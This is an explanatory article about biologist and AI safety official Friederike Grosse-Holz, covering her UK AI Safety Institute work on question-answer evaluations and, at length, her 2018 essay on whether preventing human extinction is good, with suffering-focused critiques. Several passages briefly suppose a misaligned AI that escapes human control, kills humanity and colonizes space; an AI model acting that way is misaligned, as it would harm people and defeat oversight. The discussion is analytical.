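# Friederike Grosse-Holz and the Value of Preventing Human Extinction

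## Who is Friederike Grosse-Holz, and what has she worked on?

Friederike M. Grosse-Holz is a biologist by training who has worked on AI safety for the UK AI Safety Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. She is also the second author of *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018), a long essay on whether preventing human extinction is good. A future with humanity could turn out worse than one without, so the essay treats the question as open, though people who care about the far future sometimes take the answer for granted. It concludes in favour of preventing extinction on most of the moral views it considers. People still read the essay because critics, many of them more worried about future suffering than about extinction, have continued to dispute it.

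### From plant science to investing

Her early research was about using plants to make medicines. In *Three unrelated protease inhibitors enhance accumulation of pharmaceutical recombinant proteins*, Grosse-Holz, Madeira and colleagues (2018) worked with *Nicotiana benthamiana*, a relative of tobacco. Researchers infiltrate its leaves with a bacterium that carries a foreign gene into the plant's cells, and the leaves then produce the protein that the gene encodes. But the plant also makes proteases, enzymes that cut up proteins, including the product. The team, most of them at Oxford's Department of Plant Sciences, tried 29 candidate protease inhibitors on three proteins: an enzyme, the hormone erythropoietin and an antibody. Only one of the inhibitors proposed in earlier work helped, but the team found three new ones that did. The paper came out in May 2018, a little over six months before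 the essay.

She holds an Oxford doctorate in plant biotechnology, according to *Friederike Grosse Holz*, an undated biography from the Foresight Institute. When it was written, she had been a management consultant at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and had become a director at Blue Horizon, an investment firm focused on food. She sat on the boards of companies in Blue Horizon's portfolio and co-wrote the *Food for Thought* reports, which the firm published with BCG. The biography also describes her as an active member of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It credits her with joint work that informed the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre that studies such questions. The biography doesn't name this work, but it is probably her essay with Brauner.

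The Foresight biography stops at Blue Horizon. A later one, CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, from an annual Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, covers only her biology background, the UK institute and the AI Office. Neither mentions the essay by title, so identifying her as the same person throughout is an inference, though a fairly safe one, based on the rare name, the training in biology and a shared outlook. The first biography describes her as "excited about safeguarding humanity's long-term future", and the second as "committed to building a flourishing future".

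### Testing what AI models know

Grosse-Holz worked on the overlap between AI and the life sciences at the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government set up to test the most capable AI models and renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, written in 2024 by Grosse-Holz and a colleague there, Ole Jorgensen, describes how the institute ran one of its basic tests, in which a model answers hundreds of questions and a computer scores the answers.

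The institute relied mostly on open questions, with answers that typically ran from 100 to 400 words. Multiple-choice questions are trivial to score, but a model can get them right by ruling out the wrong options, and people who use a chatbot don't give it options to choose from. Most of the post deals with the problems that open questions create.

Good questions started from a risk model, an account of who might do harm with an AI system and which of its abilities would help them. Each question had to be relevant to the risk model and sound like the person it described. For example, a layperson's question might include a common misconception, and an expert's might combine two fields of research. Questions also had to be new, so that the AI system could not recall the answers from its training data. Question-writers often slipped into writing something more like an exam question than a real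 request.

Each question came with written guidance on what made an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The middle grade helped evaluators see early progress, because all-or-nothing marking gives a model that is getting close to the right answer the same mark as one that is nowhere near it. The guidance also had to fit the question exactly. For example, if a question is only about the name of the British prime minister and the guidance adds the date of the election, an automated grader may mark down a correct answer for leaving out the date. The institute usually went through two or three rounds of trial answers and revisions before it settled on a set.

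When a model refuses some questions, its score depends on whether those questions are counted. A model that attempts 60 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right scores 45% on the whole set but 75% on the questions it attempted. Tracking both figures proved useful in the paper, because a gap between them can indicate that the model lacked tools or was trained to be reluctant, rather than that it didn't know the answers.

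They also wanted to see each model at its best, so they tuned the prompts, tools and settings for each one separately. With enough tuning, a model can do well on the questions used for tuning and on no others. To guard against this, the institute followed standard practice in machine learning. It took worked examples for the prompts from one set of questions, chose the best techniques on a second set, and ran the final test on a third. It collected several answers to each question, typically five, and averaged the grades. The researchers acknowledged one compromise, which is that the procedure estimates what a highly skilled user could get out of a model, not what most users get.

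The grader was itself a language model. It read the question, the guidance and the answer, reasoned step by step, and then chose one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect, or no answer. To check it, human experts, typically with doctorates in the relevant field, graded a smaller sample by hand. The team measured the agreement between human and machine with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

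α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure suits ordered grades because it can treat marking a correct answer as incorrect as a larger disagreement than marking it as partially correct. The institute typically saw values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets. This agreement is good but not perfect, and the authors argued that comparisons between models and humans stay fair as long as the grader's mistakes do not favour one group. They had so far found no sign of graders favouring their own outputs. Better prompts had improved the grader most. Having it grade the same answer several times and taking the most common result helped less, and repeats beyond ten hardly helped at all. Good grading of one model's answers did not guarantee good grading of the next model's,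 so the experts typically graded 50 fresh answers in each evaluation of a much more capable or unfamiliar model.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Experts with ample time and web access give a rough upper limit for human performance, while novices in a hurry are closer to an average user without AI. The team advised agreeing in advance, with the people who would read the results, on which comparison would count as worrying. Paying human participants was harder than expected. When participants received a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some responded to hard questions by typing a short wrong answer and moving on. The team began asking colleagues before large experiments how they would cheat the payment scheme.

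The post comes from an early stage of this kind of testing, and its example of an evaluated model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024. It contains no scores for particular models, so it shows the institute's methods but not its results. The post does not treat good answers as proof of danger. It says a full assessment would always add other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised controlled trials that test whether a model's help makes people better at something.

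### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

By early 2025 Grosse-Holz had moved to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The École normale supérieure in Paris lists her with the AI Office on its speaker page, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, for a session on AI in the life sciences on 11 February 2025.

Her exact rank is less clear. CPDP gives her title as "Lead of AI Safety at the EU AI Office", but this cannot have meant head of the AI safety unit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported for the news service MLex that the head's post had been vacant from the office's opening in June 2024 until Delescluse's appointment in December 2025. Grosse-Holz may well have led work on AI safety without heading the unit.

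She also spoke for the Commission on a panel about the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. CPDP's *Balancing (AI) Act* lists Microsoft as the panel's organiser. Marta Ziosi, another speaker, was a vice-chair in the group drafting the Code. The programme lists no such role for Grosse-Holz, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) attributes the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. These sources therefore link her to the Code only as an official who discussed it publicly.

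The Code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Office can evaluate models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions. These powers came into full effect in August 2026. More than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

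The last firm date for Grosse-Holz's own role there is February 2025. The panel on the Code probably took place a few months later. Ziosi's biography still lists her as vice-chair, which suggests a date before the Code was published in July 2025, and CPDP (2025) held that year's conference in May.

### The essay and its question

The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 9 December 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, funded the work, and the authors state that the views are their own. According to a note at the end, Brauner conceived the article and its arguments, and he and Grosse-Holz structured and wrote it together. They thank William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, for comments, as well as Brian Tomasik and Lukas Gloor, two writers who give priority to preventing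 suffering and so had reason to doubt the essay's conclusion.

In the title, "extinction risk reduction" means efforts to make human extinction less likely, such as work on biosecurity. "Expected value" is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of a future worth −80. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. The result is positive even though survival has a 40% chance of leading to a terrible future, and the title uses "positive" only in this sense.

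The expected value of humanity's future is still not the expected value of trying to protect it. If an effort lowers the probability of extinction by some amount *d*, then roughly:

value of the effort = *d* × (value of the future with humanity − value of the future without humanity) + value of the effort's other effects

The three parts of the essay roughly correspond to the three quantities on the right side of the formula. The formula also shows why somebody could expect humanity's future to be bad and still support reducing extinction risk, if the future without humanity would be worse or if the same efforts would do a lot of good in other ways, for instance by making states more cooperative.

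The paper replaces "the future with humanity" with a more specific term, (post-)human space colonization. The term covers any settlement of space that originates from human civilization, including settlement by an AI that humans built and then lost control of. The paper focuses on space because so many beings could live there. If settled space could hold a billion times as many beings as Earth ever will, then even a 1% chance of settlement (again an invented figure) contributes ten million times as many expected beings as a certain future on Earth. Nearly all the expected good and bad therefore lies in space, provided that distant beings count the same as near ones.

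### What the essay takes for granted

The essay's first assumption is that it matters morally what happens in the billions of years to come, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not argue for it. In the forum discussion (headed *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* in one copy), a reader complained that the essay skipped discounting, the question of whether to give future benefits less weight than present ones. One of the two agreed, but replied that others had dealt with the question elsewhere and that the essay only works out what follows if we care about the long term. The reader was not satisfied, since he could not see how anyone sets priorities with no discounting at all. The reply is fair, but it means the essay has little to offer a person who discounts the future heavily.

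The second assumption is that we should aim to satisfy our reflected preferences, the moral preferences we would have after an ideal process of learning and reflection. Someone who cares nothing for insects today might care a great deal after learning more about what insects feel. The essay does not specify the process. Some people would want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion before settling their values, while others would keep most of their present intuitions and only correct their facts. The essay's standard of "good" therefore depends on whose reflection one has in mind, and its answer could differ from person to person unless everyone's values would converge. According to a footnote, convergence depends on unsolved questions about the nature of morality.

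Most of the arguments also assume consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by the state of the world they bring about. The paper does not address the view that humanity has a duty to carry on its ancestors' projects, whatever the consequences.

The core of the first part adds the total welfarist view, which holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of all sentient beings in it, including those who come to exist because of our choices. Welfare here includes pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences, and more complex values. Two beings with the same good life are worth twice as much as one, however far in the future they live. The contested implication is that creating a happy being makes the world better. Many people think it is good to make existing people happy but neutral to create extra happy people. For them, an empty universe is no loss to anyone,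 and much of the case for filling it disappears.

These assumptions don't settle how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. In the paper, disvalue means whatever makes the world worse on a given moral view, above all suffering. A view is disvalue-focused if it holds that preventing disvalue matters much more than creating value, and suffering-focused views are the main example. If a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering count the same, a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering has a total value of +90. If a unit of suffering counts twenty times as much, the total is 100 − 200 = −100. If space colonization made that future a thousand times bigger, both totals would grow a thousandfold, so the future would be an enormous good on the first weighting and a catastrophe on the second.

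Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the expected value of reducing extinction risk depends most on how strongly one's moral view focuses on disvalue. They accept that, on a strongly disvalue-focused view, reducing the risk looks like a bad idea at first glance. This might hold even if the future had a much better ratio of happiness to suffering than today, because a larger population would still contain more suffering in absolute terms.

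## Would a future with humanity be good, and could our descendants correct our mistakes?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by scaling up the lives that exist now to estimate whether space colonization would do more good than harm. They imagine that humanity, much as we know it, settles other planets and brings farmed and wild animals along, and they ask whether total welfare would be positive or negative. They leave out digital minds, and they admit that the exercise may be too simple because a civilization able to cross interstellar space will probably look very little like ours.

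### Adding up today's lives

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that total human welfare is positive on a large majority of consequentialist views and will probably improve. In nearly every country, most people say in surveys that they are happy, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't treat either fact as proof. People may rate their own lives too highly, and someone whose life is bad may keep living for the sake of a child or out of fear of hell. The worst-off might also suffer so intensely that their pain outweighs everyone else's contentment.

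Farmed animals probably have negative welfare overall, since about 93% of them live on factory farms. They may not lower the total for long if moral concern or cheap substitutes end factory farming, though meat consumption per person has grown for more than fifty years. Wild animals affect the total far more, because there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for each living human. Most small species produce many young, most of which die early and painfully, so the total welfare of these species could easily be negative.

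A lot then depends on how much an insect's welfare counts relative to a human's. The authors tested two weightings in a mathematical model. If a being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, the total is positive, because the spread of happy humans outweighs the spread of suffering wild animals. Weighting by the square root of that number makes the total negative, because the animals' suffering then outweighs the humans' happiness.

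A comparison of humans and ants shows why. A human has about 86 billion neurons and an ant about 250,000, so on a plain neuron count one human weighs as much as 344,000 ants. Taking the square root shrinks big numbers far more than small ones, and on that scale one human weighs as much as only about 590 ants. Suppose each human settler brings 100,000 ants into existence (an invented figure), and an ant's life is as bad, for its weight, as a human's is good. Counting a human life as 1, the total per settler is 1 − 0.29 = +0.71 on the neuron count and 1 − 170, or about −169, on the square root.

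However, neuron counting alone does not make the total positive. With today's ratio of at least 100 million insects per human, the same sum is about −290 even on the plain count. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, did a similar calculation for the animals alive now, raising neuron counts to different powers (1 gives the plain count and 0.5 the square root). He found that soil animals such as nematodes and mites outweigh humans at every power up to 1.24. This rests on his guess that their lives are mildly bad, and it covers only the present. But it suggests that the essay's positive result depends heavily on its assumptions about how animal numbers and animal lives will change. The essay itself lists the future ratio of insects to humans, and the chance that humanity will one day improve wild animals' lives, among several low-confidence assumptions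 that could change the total's sign again.

Neuron counts are also a doubtful measure of moral weight. In *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron count reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. He recommends combining neuron counts with other measures.

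So Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw no verdict from the model, and their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum says that this kind of tallying "isn't a good idea". Their deeper reason is that it means projecting from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million more years on Earth alone. Anyone who had tried the same exercise in the distant past might have left out animals, or not known that there was a universe to settle.

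Kruus (2025) raises a much stronger version of the same worry in *Axiological Cluelessness*. He grants that welfare and morals have improved so far but denies that anyone can extrapolate the trend over millions of years. He cites, among other evidence, Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, in which accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Kruus adds that general principles about human behaviour might stop holding too. If he is right, the worry also applies to the essay's second argument, which relies on such principles.

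### What future agents will want

The second argument, which does not require counting insects, starts from the observation that people have steadily become better at getting what they want, and that agents able to colonize space will be much better still. The state of the future should then depend heavily on what those agents want, and above all on their "other-regarding" preferences. These are preferences about the world that do not depend on any effect on the person who holds them. For example, parents want their children to be happy even if they will never find out. Such preferences can also be cruel, as when someone hates an enemy enough to want him to suffer, even with nothing to gain from it.

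Natural selection might strip these preferences away. Human altruism probably evolved because helping members of a small tribe usually helped one's own genes, and a more calculating agent could cooperate only when it benefited from doing so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with an argument from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. An altruist who plans far ahead will also gather resources and resist selfish rivals, since this serves altruistic ends later, so selection would favour patience more than selfishness. Future generations might also coordinate to stop the selection altogether. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also quote Brian Tomasik, who accepts that altruism might survive but points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. They settle on a middle position, that a considerable part of what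 future agents want will probably still concern others.

The essay then compares those wants with our own reflected preferences. Future agents with parallel preferences want what we would want, while those with anti-parallel preferences value exactly what we find bad. Agents with orthogonal preferences fall in between and are indifferent to what we care about. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paper clips and has nothing against flourishing life, just as we have nothing against paper clips.

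Future agents who care about moral reflection will be better placed to do it than we are, with more time, more intelligence and perhaps machines that let them feel what another creature feels. The authors expect such agents' values to end up closer to parallel to ours than to anti-parallel. Other agents may never reflect. Humans could lose control to an AI, or human values could drift, perhaps especially fast in digital minds that no longer share the structure of a human brain. But there is no particular reason for drift to end at the exact opposite of our values, because an agent could want a vast number of things and only a few of them are things we hate. Suppose that on reflection we would want some class of beings to be free. Future agents might well ignore those beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted to keep them unfree.

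The authors argue that most people would, all else equal, prefer others to be happy, and that societies reflect this by banning harm but not help. A future that inherits current human values could also inherit sadism and the desire for revenge. But if 5% of a population wants to hurt some powerless group and 95% objects, the law will usually keep harm below what the 5% would like. The authors concede that they cannot quantify the overall balance.

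Even if all of this is right, the future could be terrible. People who buy cheap meat do not want chickens to suffer, and slave owners mostly wanted labour. In both cases the harm was a side effect, and it was larger than the benefit. Agents with orthogonal preferences could cause such harm on an astronomical scale, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that in some of the most discussed scenarios of vast future suffering, the suffering is a side effect. People with harmless-looking preferences can also favour opposite actions. Someone who wants to conserve ecosystems does not want wild animals to suffer, but she will oppose a person who would shrink a habitat to reduce their suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take some comfort from the fact that people with orthogonal aims can bargain, while people with truly opposite aims have little to trade.

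### Sentient tools and minds made for bliss

According to the essay, the powerful agents will probably be fine, because they will use their tools to improve their own lives, and a civilization that survives long enough to colonize space is probably good at cooperating. But they might be a small minority. The beings most at risk are sentient tools, which are powerless beings that others create because they are useful, such as farmed animals or digital minds. If digital minds can feel anything, their owners could run enormous numbers of sentient beings.

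An owner who doesn't care how a tool feels will leave its welfare at whatever level suits the task. For animals that level may be negative, and the essay gives evolutionary reasons why pain might be more intense than pleasure. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, a loss larger than the gain from any single meal. Painful events also tend to be shorter, because animals escape them, so the pain has to be stronger to teach the same lesson. Pleasure fades because otherwise animals would keep eating long after they had had enough. Designers of digital minds need not copy any of this, so nobody knows what the default welfare of such minds would be. The authors add that even a little concern from owners could be enough to remove most of the suffering, because they expect that this would preserve most of the productivity. They admit this would fail if suffering were very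 important for doing the work.

The authors distinguish sentient tools from minds created for the sake of their experience. An altruist might fill computers with minds in bliss, while a sadist, or a blackmailer who wants to put pressure on altruists, might fill them with minds in agony. Such minds could contain far more feeling per unit of resources than a worker's mind does. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of the experience is at its peak. A mind designed for intense experience would waste much less. Because the authors expect altruists to far outnumber sadists, they expect much more bliss than agony, possibly enough to outweigh the side effects on sentient tools even if most agents are indifferent.

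Again with invented numbers, agents might spend 100 units of resources on ordinary work, with each unit causing 1 unit of suffering in sentient tools. They might also spend 2 units on minds in bliss and 0.1 units on minds in agony, with each unit producing 100 units of happiness or suffering. The total is −100 + 200 − 10 = +90. If the specially made minds are only half as efficient, the total drops to −100 + 100 − 5 = −5. If they keep their full efficiency but suffering counts double, the total is 200 − 220 = −20. The argument therefore depends on purpose-made minds being very efficient and suffering counting not much more than happiness, as well as on kindness exceeding cruelty. Critics have since attacked it on several of these points.

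Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the expected value of (post-)human space colonization is negative only on relatively strongly disvalue-focused views, and positive on a majority of welfarist views, though "not overwhelming majority". They explain in a footnote that the expected value can be positive even if most futures aren't good. In good futures, agents use many resources to produce what we value. In bad futures, agents mostly pursue goals we don't care about and put very few resources into optimizing for what we find bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect good futures to be further above zero in value than bad futures are below it. This argument is the main support for their optimism about space, but it won't persuade anyone who expects their own values, after reflection, to differ sharply from most other people's.

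### Could our descendants call it off?

Someone who finds these questions too uncertain might want to postpone the decision. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out whether settling space would be good and stay at home if it would not, whereas extinction permanently removes that choice. The essay does not rest on this argument, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz call it weak in their forum summary, although it seems to favour survival whatever one thinks of the future.

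They use "option value" narrowly, to mean the value of letting later agents decide not to colonize space. Future agents will also learn and adapt in many other ways, but the essay's other arguments already include those. Option value in this sense is very unlikely to be negative, because if agents hold back for altruistic reasons at all, they are unlikely to do so in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to colonize.

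Later agents could improve on a decision made today only if they had better values than ours or a better idea of what colonization would be like. Their values need not match ours exactly. If we care about one thing and they care equally about that and two others, their superior knowledge might still get us more of what we want than our own choice would. But they would also have to act on their judgement despite strong economic incentives to expand, and coordinate well enough that no group set out on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that these conditions work as a threshold. Agents who are somewhat wiser than we are but cannot stop every group from colonizing space do not really have the option of leaving it uncolonized.

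The main weakness of this argument is that agents altruistic and coordinated enough to refrain from settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly decently anyway. Most of the expected disvalue comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI that humans built and lost control of, and those agents would not refrain.

A footnote in the essay illustrates this with made-up numbers. In the example, there is a 50% chance that ideal reflection would lead us to a disvalue-focused view, and a 50% chance that it would lead us to a balanced view that also values creating good things. Separately, there is a 50% chance that indifferent agents control the future and a 50% chance that good agents do, meaning agents with exactly our reflected preferences.

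| Value of space colonization | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

With equal weights, the four outcomes average (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) ÷ 4 = −3.75. Now let the good agents decline to colonize whenever they find that colonization would be bad. The −10 becomes 0 and nothing else changes, because the indifferent agents go ahead regardless. The new average is −1.25. Option value has added 2.5, and the sign is still negative. If someone could instead have prevented the −100, the average would have risen by 25, ten times as much. (All of these figures treat a universe without humanity as worth zero, an assumption that the essay later drops.)

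Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled option value more generally. They assumed with 90% confidence that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect veto over every bad future would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much. They say that the figure depends on the kind of doubt one has. Somebody who trusts future agents but can't decide how much suffering matters should put a higher value on the option, since those agents may work out the answer, while somebody who mainly fears that future agents won't be altruistic gains nothing by deferring to them.

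### Rozendal's version of the objection

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, takes the option value argument apart premise by premise. He draws it from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reconstructs it as follows:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If so, it is worth a great deal, as an option, to keep our ability to tell what is valuable and to shape the future by it.
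3. Therefore keeping that ability has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction preserves it.

The conclusion is that preventing extinction has great option value. Rozendal criticizes the second premise. An option is valuable when we don't know whether we'll need it, when losing it would be irreversible, and when we will be able to choose later using what we learn. Human civilization meets the first condition and mostly meets the second, although another intelligent species could evolve in the time Earth has left. He thinks the argument fails on the third, because the option exists only if future people are both able and willing to change course, and in that case the future would probably look good already.

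The objection is sound, but it seems to apply more to the fourth premise than to the second. If humanity kept the ability to recognize value and act on it, the option would be very valuable. But humanity might survive without keeping that ability. Rozendal himself says that preventing extinction is necessary but not sufficient for having wise descendants.

Rozendal allows for a few exceptions. A wise and powerful humanity might discover an unexpected reason to think the future would be better without it, or a small group of altruists might be able to end a civilization that they could not improve. But a small group with that power could also destroy a civilization with a wonderful future ahead of it. The essay's narrower option of only staying out of space does not carry this risk. The thesis is also not independent support for the essay. When Rozendal shared the section separately as *Extinction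 risk reduction has little option value*, he credited earlier work by Brauner and Grosse-Holz and said he had first learned the arguments from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation.

Later writers have added that the option might expire early. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023) quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about preventing severe future suffering and points out that if space settlers leave before humanity has finished reflecting, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard to coordinate afterwards. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that some distributions of power and values could become effectively permanent within our lifetimes, and it identifies the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a key moment. One reader of the forum post doubted that reflection would help much even if there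 were time, because thoughtful humans might knowingly accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness.

Lukas Gloor, whom the same post quotes, agrees that the simple argument misses the point but thinks a more careful version still has some force. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and our descendants might make discoveries that change how they think about it. He says option value still makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, but not a top priority for someone who thinks it unlikely that creating happiness matters a great deal.

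## What would happen without humanity, and does that answer people who put suffering first?

Gloor's reluctance to prioritize preventing extinction comes from moral views he largely shares with Brian Tomasik. Both have written for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (FRI/CLR), a research group focused on preventing future suffering. They worry that humanity's survival makes astronomical suffering possible, and they don't think creating happy beings makes up for it. The second and third parts of the essay offer reasons for preventing extinction that someone with their values could accept.

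### The case for putting suffering first

Gloor makes the moral case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), mostly through thought experiments. In one, you can either fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to a planet where a thousand beings live in misery and help them live happily. Many people would help the thousand. This might only mean that we put existing beings first, so Gloor adds a second comparison. Most people would rather let a thousand existing beings become miserable than keep them happy if that meant creating a million new miserable ones. We seem to count the suffering of possible beings in full, but not their happiness.

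He also asks whether you would prefer a painless death now or a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would choose the second. Gloor replies that accepting this bargain for yourself doesn't show that you may accept it for others. If a supercomputer ran some minds in pain and many more in pleasure, the minds in pain would get nothing in return. A large future would be similar, because the beings who suffer would mostly not be the ones who enjoy it. A total welfarist could answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about a million lives, let alone a galaxy of them. But that answer won't persuade someone who objects to letting some beings suffer so that others can be happy.

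The other half of the case is a prediction about space colonization. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a probability of about 70% that colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets or simulate huge numbers of minds that feel pain. Their computers might also rely on small programs similar enough to the brain's pain processes to suffer. His figure leaves out happiness, so it doesn't estimate whether the future would be good overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes the related complaint that discussions of humanity's future often consider only extinction and utopia, although humanity could survive and still produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

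Even so, Tomasik doesn't recommend fighting against humanity's survival. He thinks people who share his values should make a deal with those who want to settle space, accepting colonization in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants technology to abolish suffering throughout the living world, also opposes destroying civilization. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, on Pearce's site, discusses negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters. A negative utilitarian would apparently have to destroy the world if this could be done painlessly, but nobody could plan and carry it out without causing distress. In practice, people who put suffering first therefore have to decide whether to spend anything on preventing extinction.

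### If someone else colonizes space

In the second part of the essay, Brauner and Grosse-Holz drop their assumption that a universe without humanity would be worth zero. Most disasters that could kill every human would leave other animals alive, and one of them could evolve into a technological species in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left. Extraterrestrials might settle our part of the universe if we don't. If a misaligned AI, one with goals that conflict with ours, killed us, it would probably colonize space itself.

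They expect the civilizations that might replace humanity to be worse than we would be. The preferences we would hold after reflection probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than a random other civilization is. A person who thinks that human colonization of space would be bad should then expect colonization by another civilization to be worse. For that person, extinction may lead to a worse future than survival.

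A footnote in the essay gives a small model of this. Let *V* and *D* be the value and disvalue that human colonization would create, and let *v* and *d* be the same quantities for whoever replaces us. Three numbers between 0 and 1 relate the two pairs. The number *r* measures how much worse the replacement's ratio of good to bad is than ours, *a* measures how much value and disvalue the replacement creates in total compared with us, and *p* is the probability that a replacement comes along.

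*v* ÷ *d* = *r* × (*V* ÷ *D*)

*v* + *d* = *a* × (*V* + *D*)

value of extinction = *p* × (*v* − *d*)

The value of preventing extinction is then (*V* − *D*) minus the value of extinction. A pessimist believes *V* is smaller than *D*. Since *r* can't exceed 1, the replacement's ratio must also be below 1, so extinction has a negative value for the pessimist if there is any chance of a replacement.

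As an invented example, suppose a pessimist expects human colonization to create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, a total of −20, and sets *r*, *a* and *p* all at 0.5. The replacement creates half as much overall, or 50 units, with a ratio of value to disvalue of one to three, so *v* is 12.5 and *d* is 37.5. Its colonization would be worth −25 and has a 50% chance of happening, so extinction is worth −12.5. Preventing extinction is therefore worth −20 + 12.5 = −7.5. Before counting the replacement, the pessimist thought it was worth −20, so the argument removes more than half of the objection, but preventing extinction still looks bad. It would break even only if the probability of a replacement were 0.8.

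For an optimist, the effect could go either way. If human colonization instead creates 60 units of good and 40 of bad, the same settings raise the value of preventing extinction from 20 to about 23.6, because the replacement would be bad. But if the replacement were nearly as good as we are, with *r* at 0.8, the value would fall to about 17.7, because the universe would lose less without us. Based on their own rough guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think pessimists should shift considerably towards preventing extinction and optimists moderately away from it. Someone evenly split between the two positions should end up more in favour of preventing extinction.

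The size of the shift depends on guesses that a pessimist can reasonably reject. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik guesses that the chance of another species from Earth colonizing space is only about 10%, even though evolution took only 400 million years to get from insects to humans and Earth may have about 1 billion years of life left. His reason is that evolution would have to repeat some very unlikely steps. With *p* at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the pessimist in the example moves only from −20 to −17.5. Extraterrestrials would raise *p*, but nobody knows by how much.

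Tomasik made a similar calculation. He supposed that colonization under human values would be worth −0.5 and colonization by extraterrestrials −1, so humans should colonize first if the chance of extraterrestrials coming later is above 50%. But colonization that humans start might not stay under the control of human values. If there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or evolutionary pressure takes over, with results as bad as colonization by extraterrestrials, human colonization is worth −0.75 and the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to believe that the probability of extraterrestrial colonizers is that high.

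He even doubts that humans would be the lesser evil. Future humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, so their simulations would be more likely to contain what we recognize as suffering. In the essay's model, this means a low value of *a*. If *a* is below 0.4 in the example above, preventing extinction still has negative value for the pessimist, even when a replacement is certain.

The essay's notes acknowledge some of these doubts. Several readers of the draft expected their reflected preferences not to depend on anything specifically human, which would weaken the case for preferring our descendants to strangers. Humans might also be unusually bad at coordinating, perhaps worse than a civilization of intelligent ants, and so unusually likely to lose control of an AI. The authors set this last worry aside because it requires such specific judgements, but much of this part of the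 essay arguably requires them too.

### Suffering that is already out there

Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to other planets to relieve the suffering of wild creatures there. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more general argument. If the universe already contains beings or things that we would care about on reflection, our descendants could improve their condition, and extinction would leave them without help. This matters most to people with disvalue-focused views, who otherwise seem to have little to gain from humanity's survival and a lot to lose.

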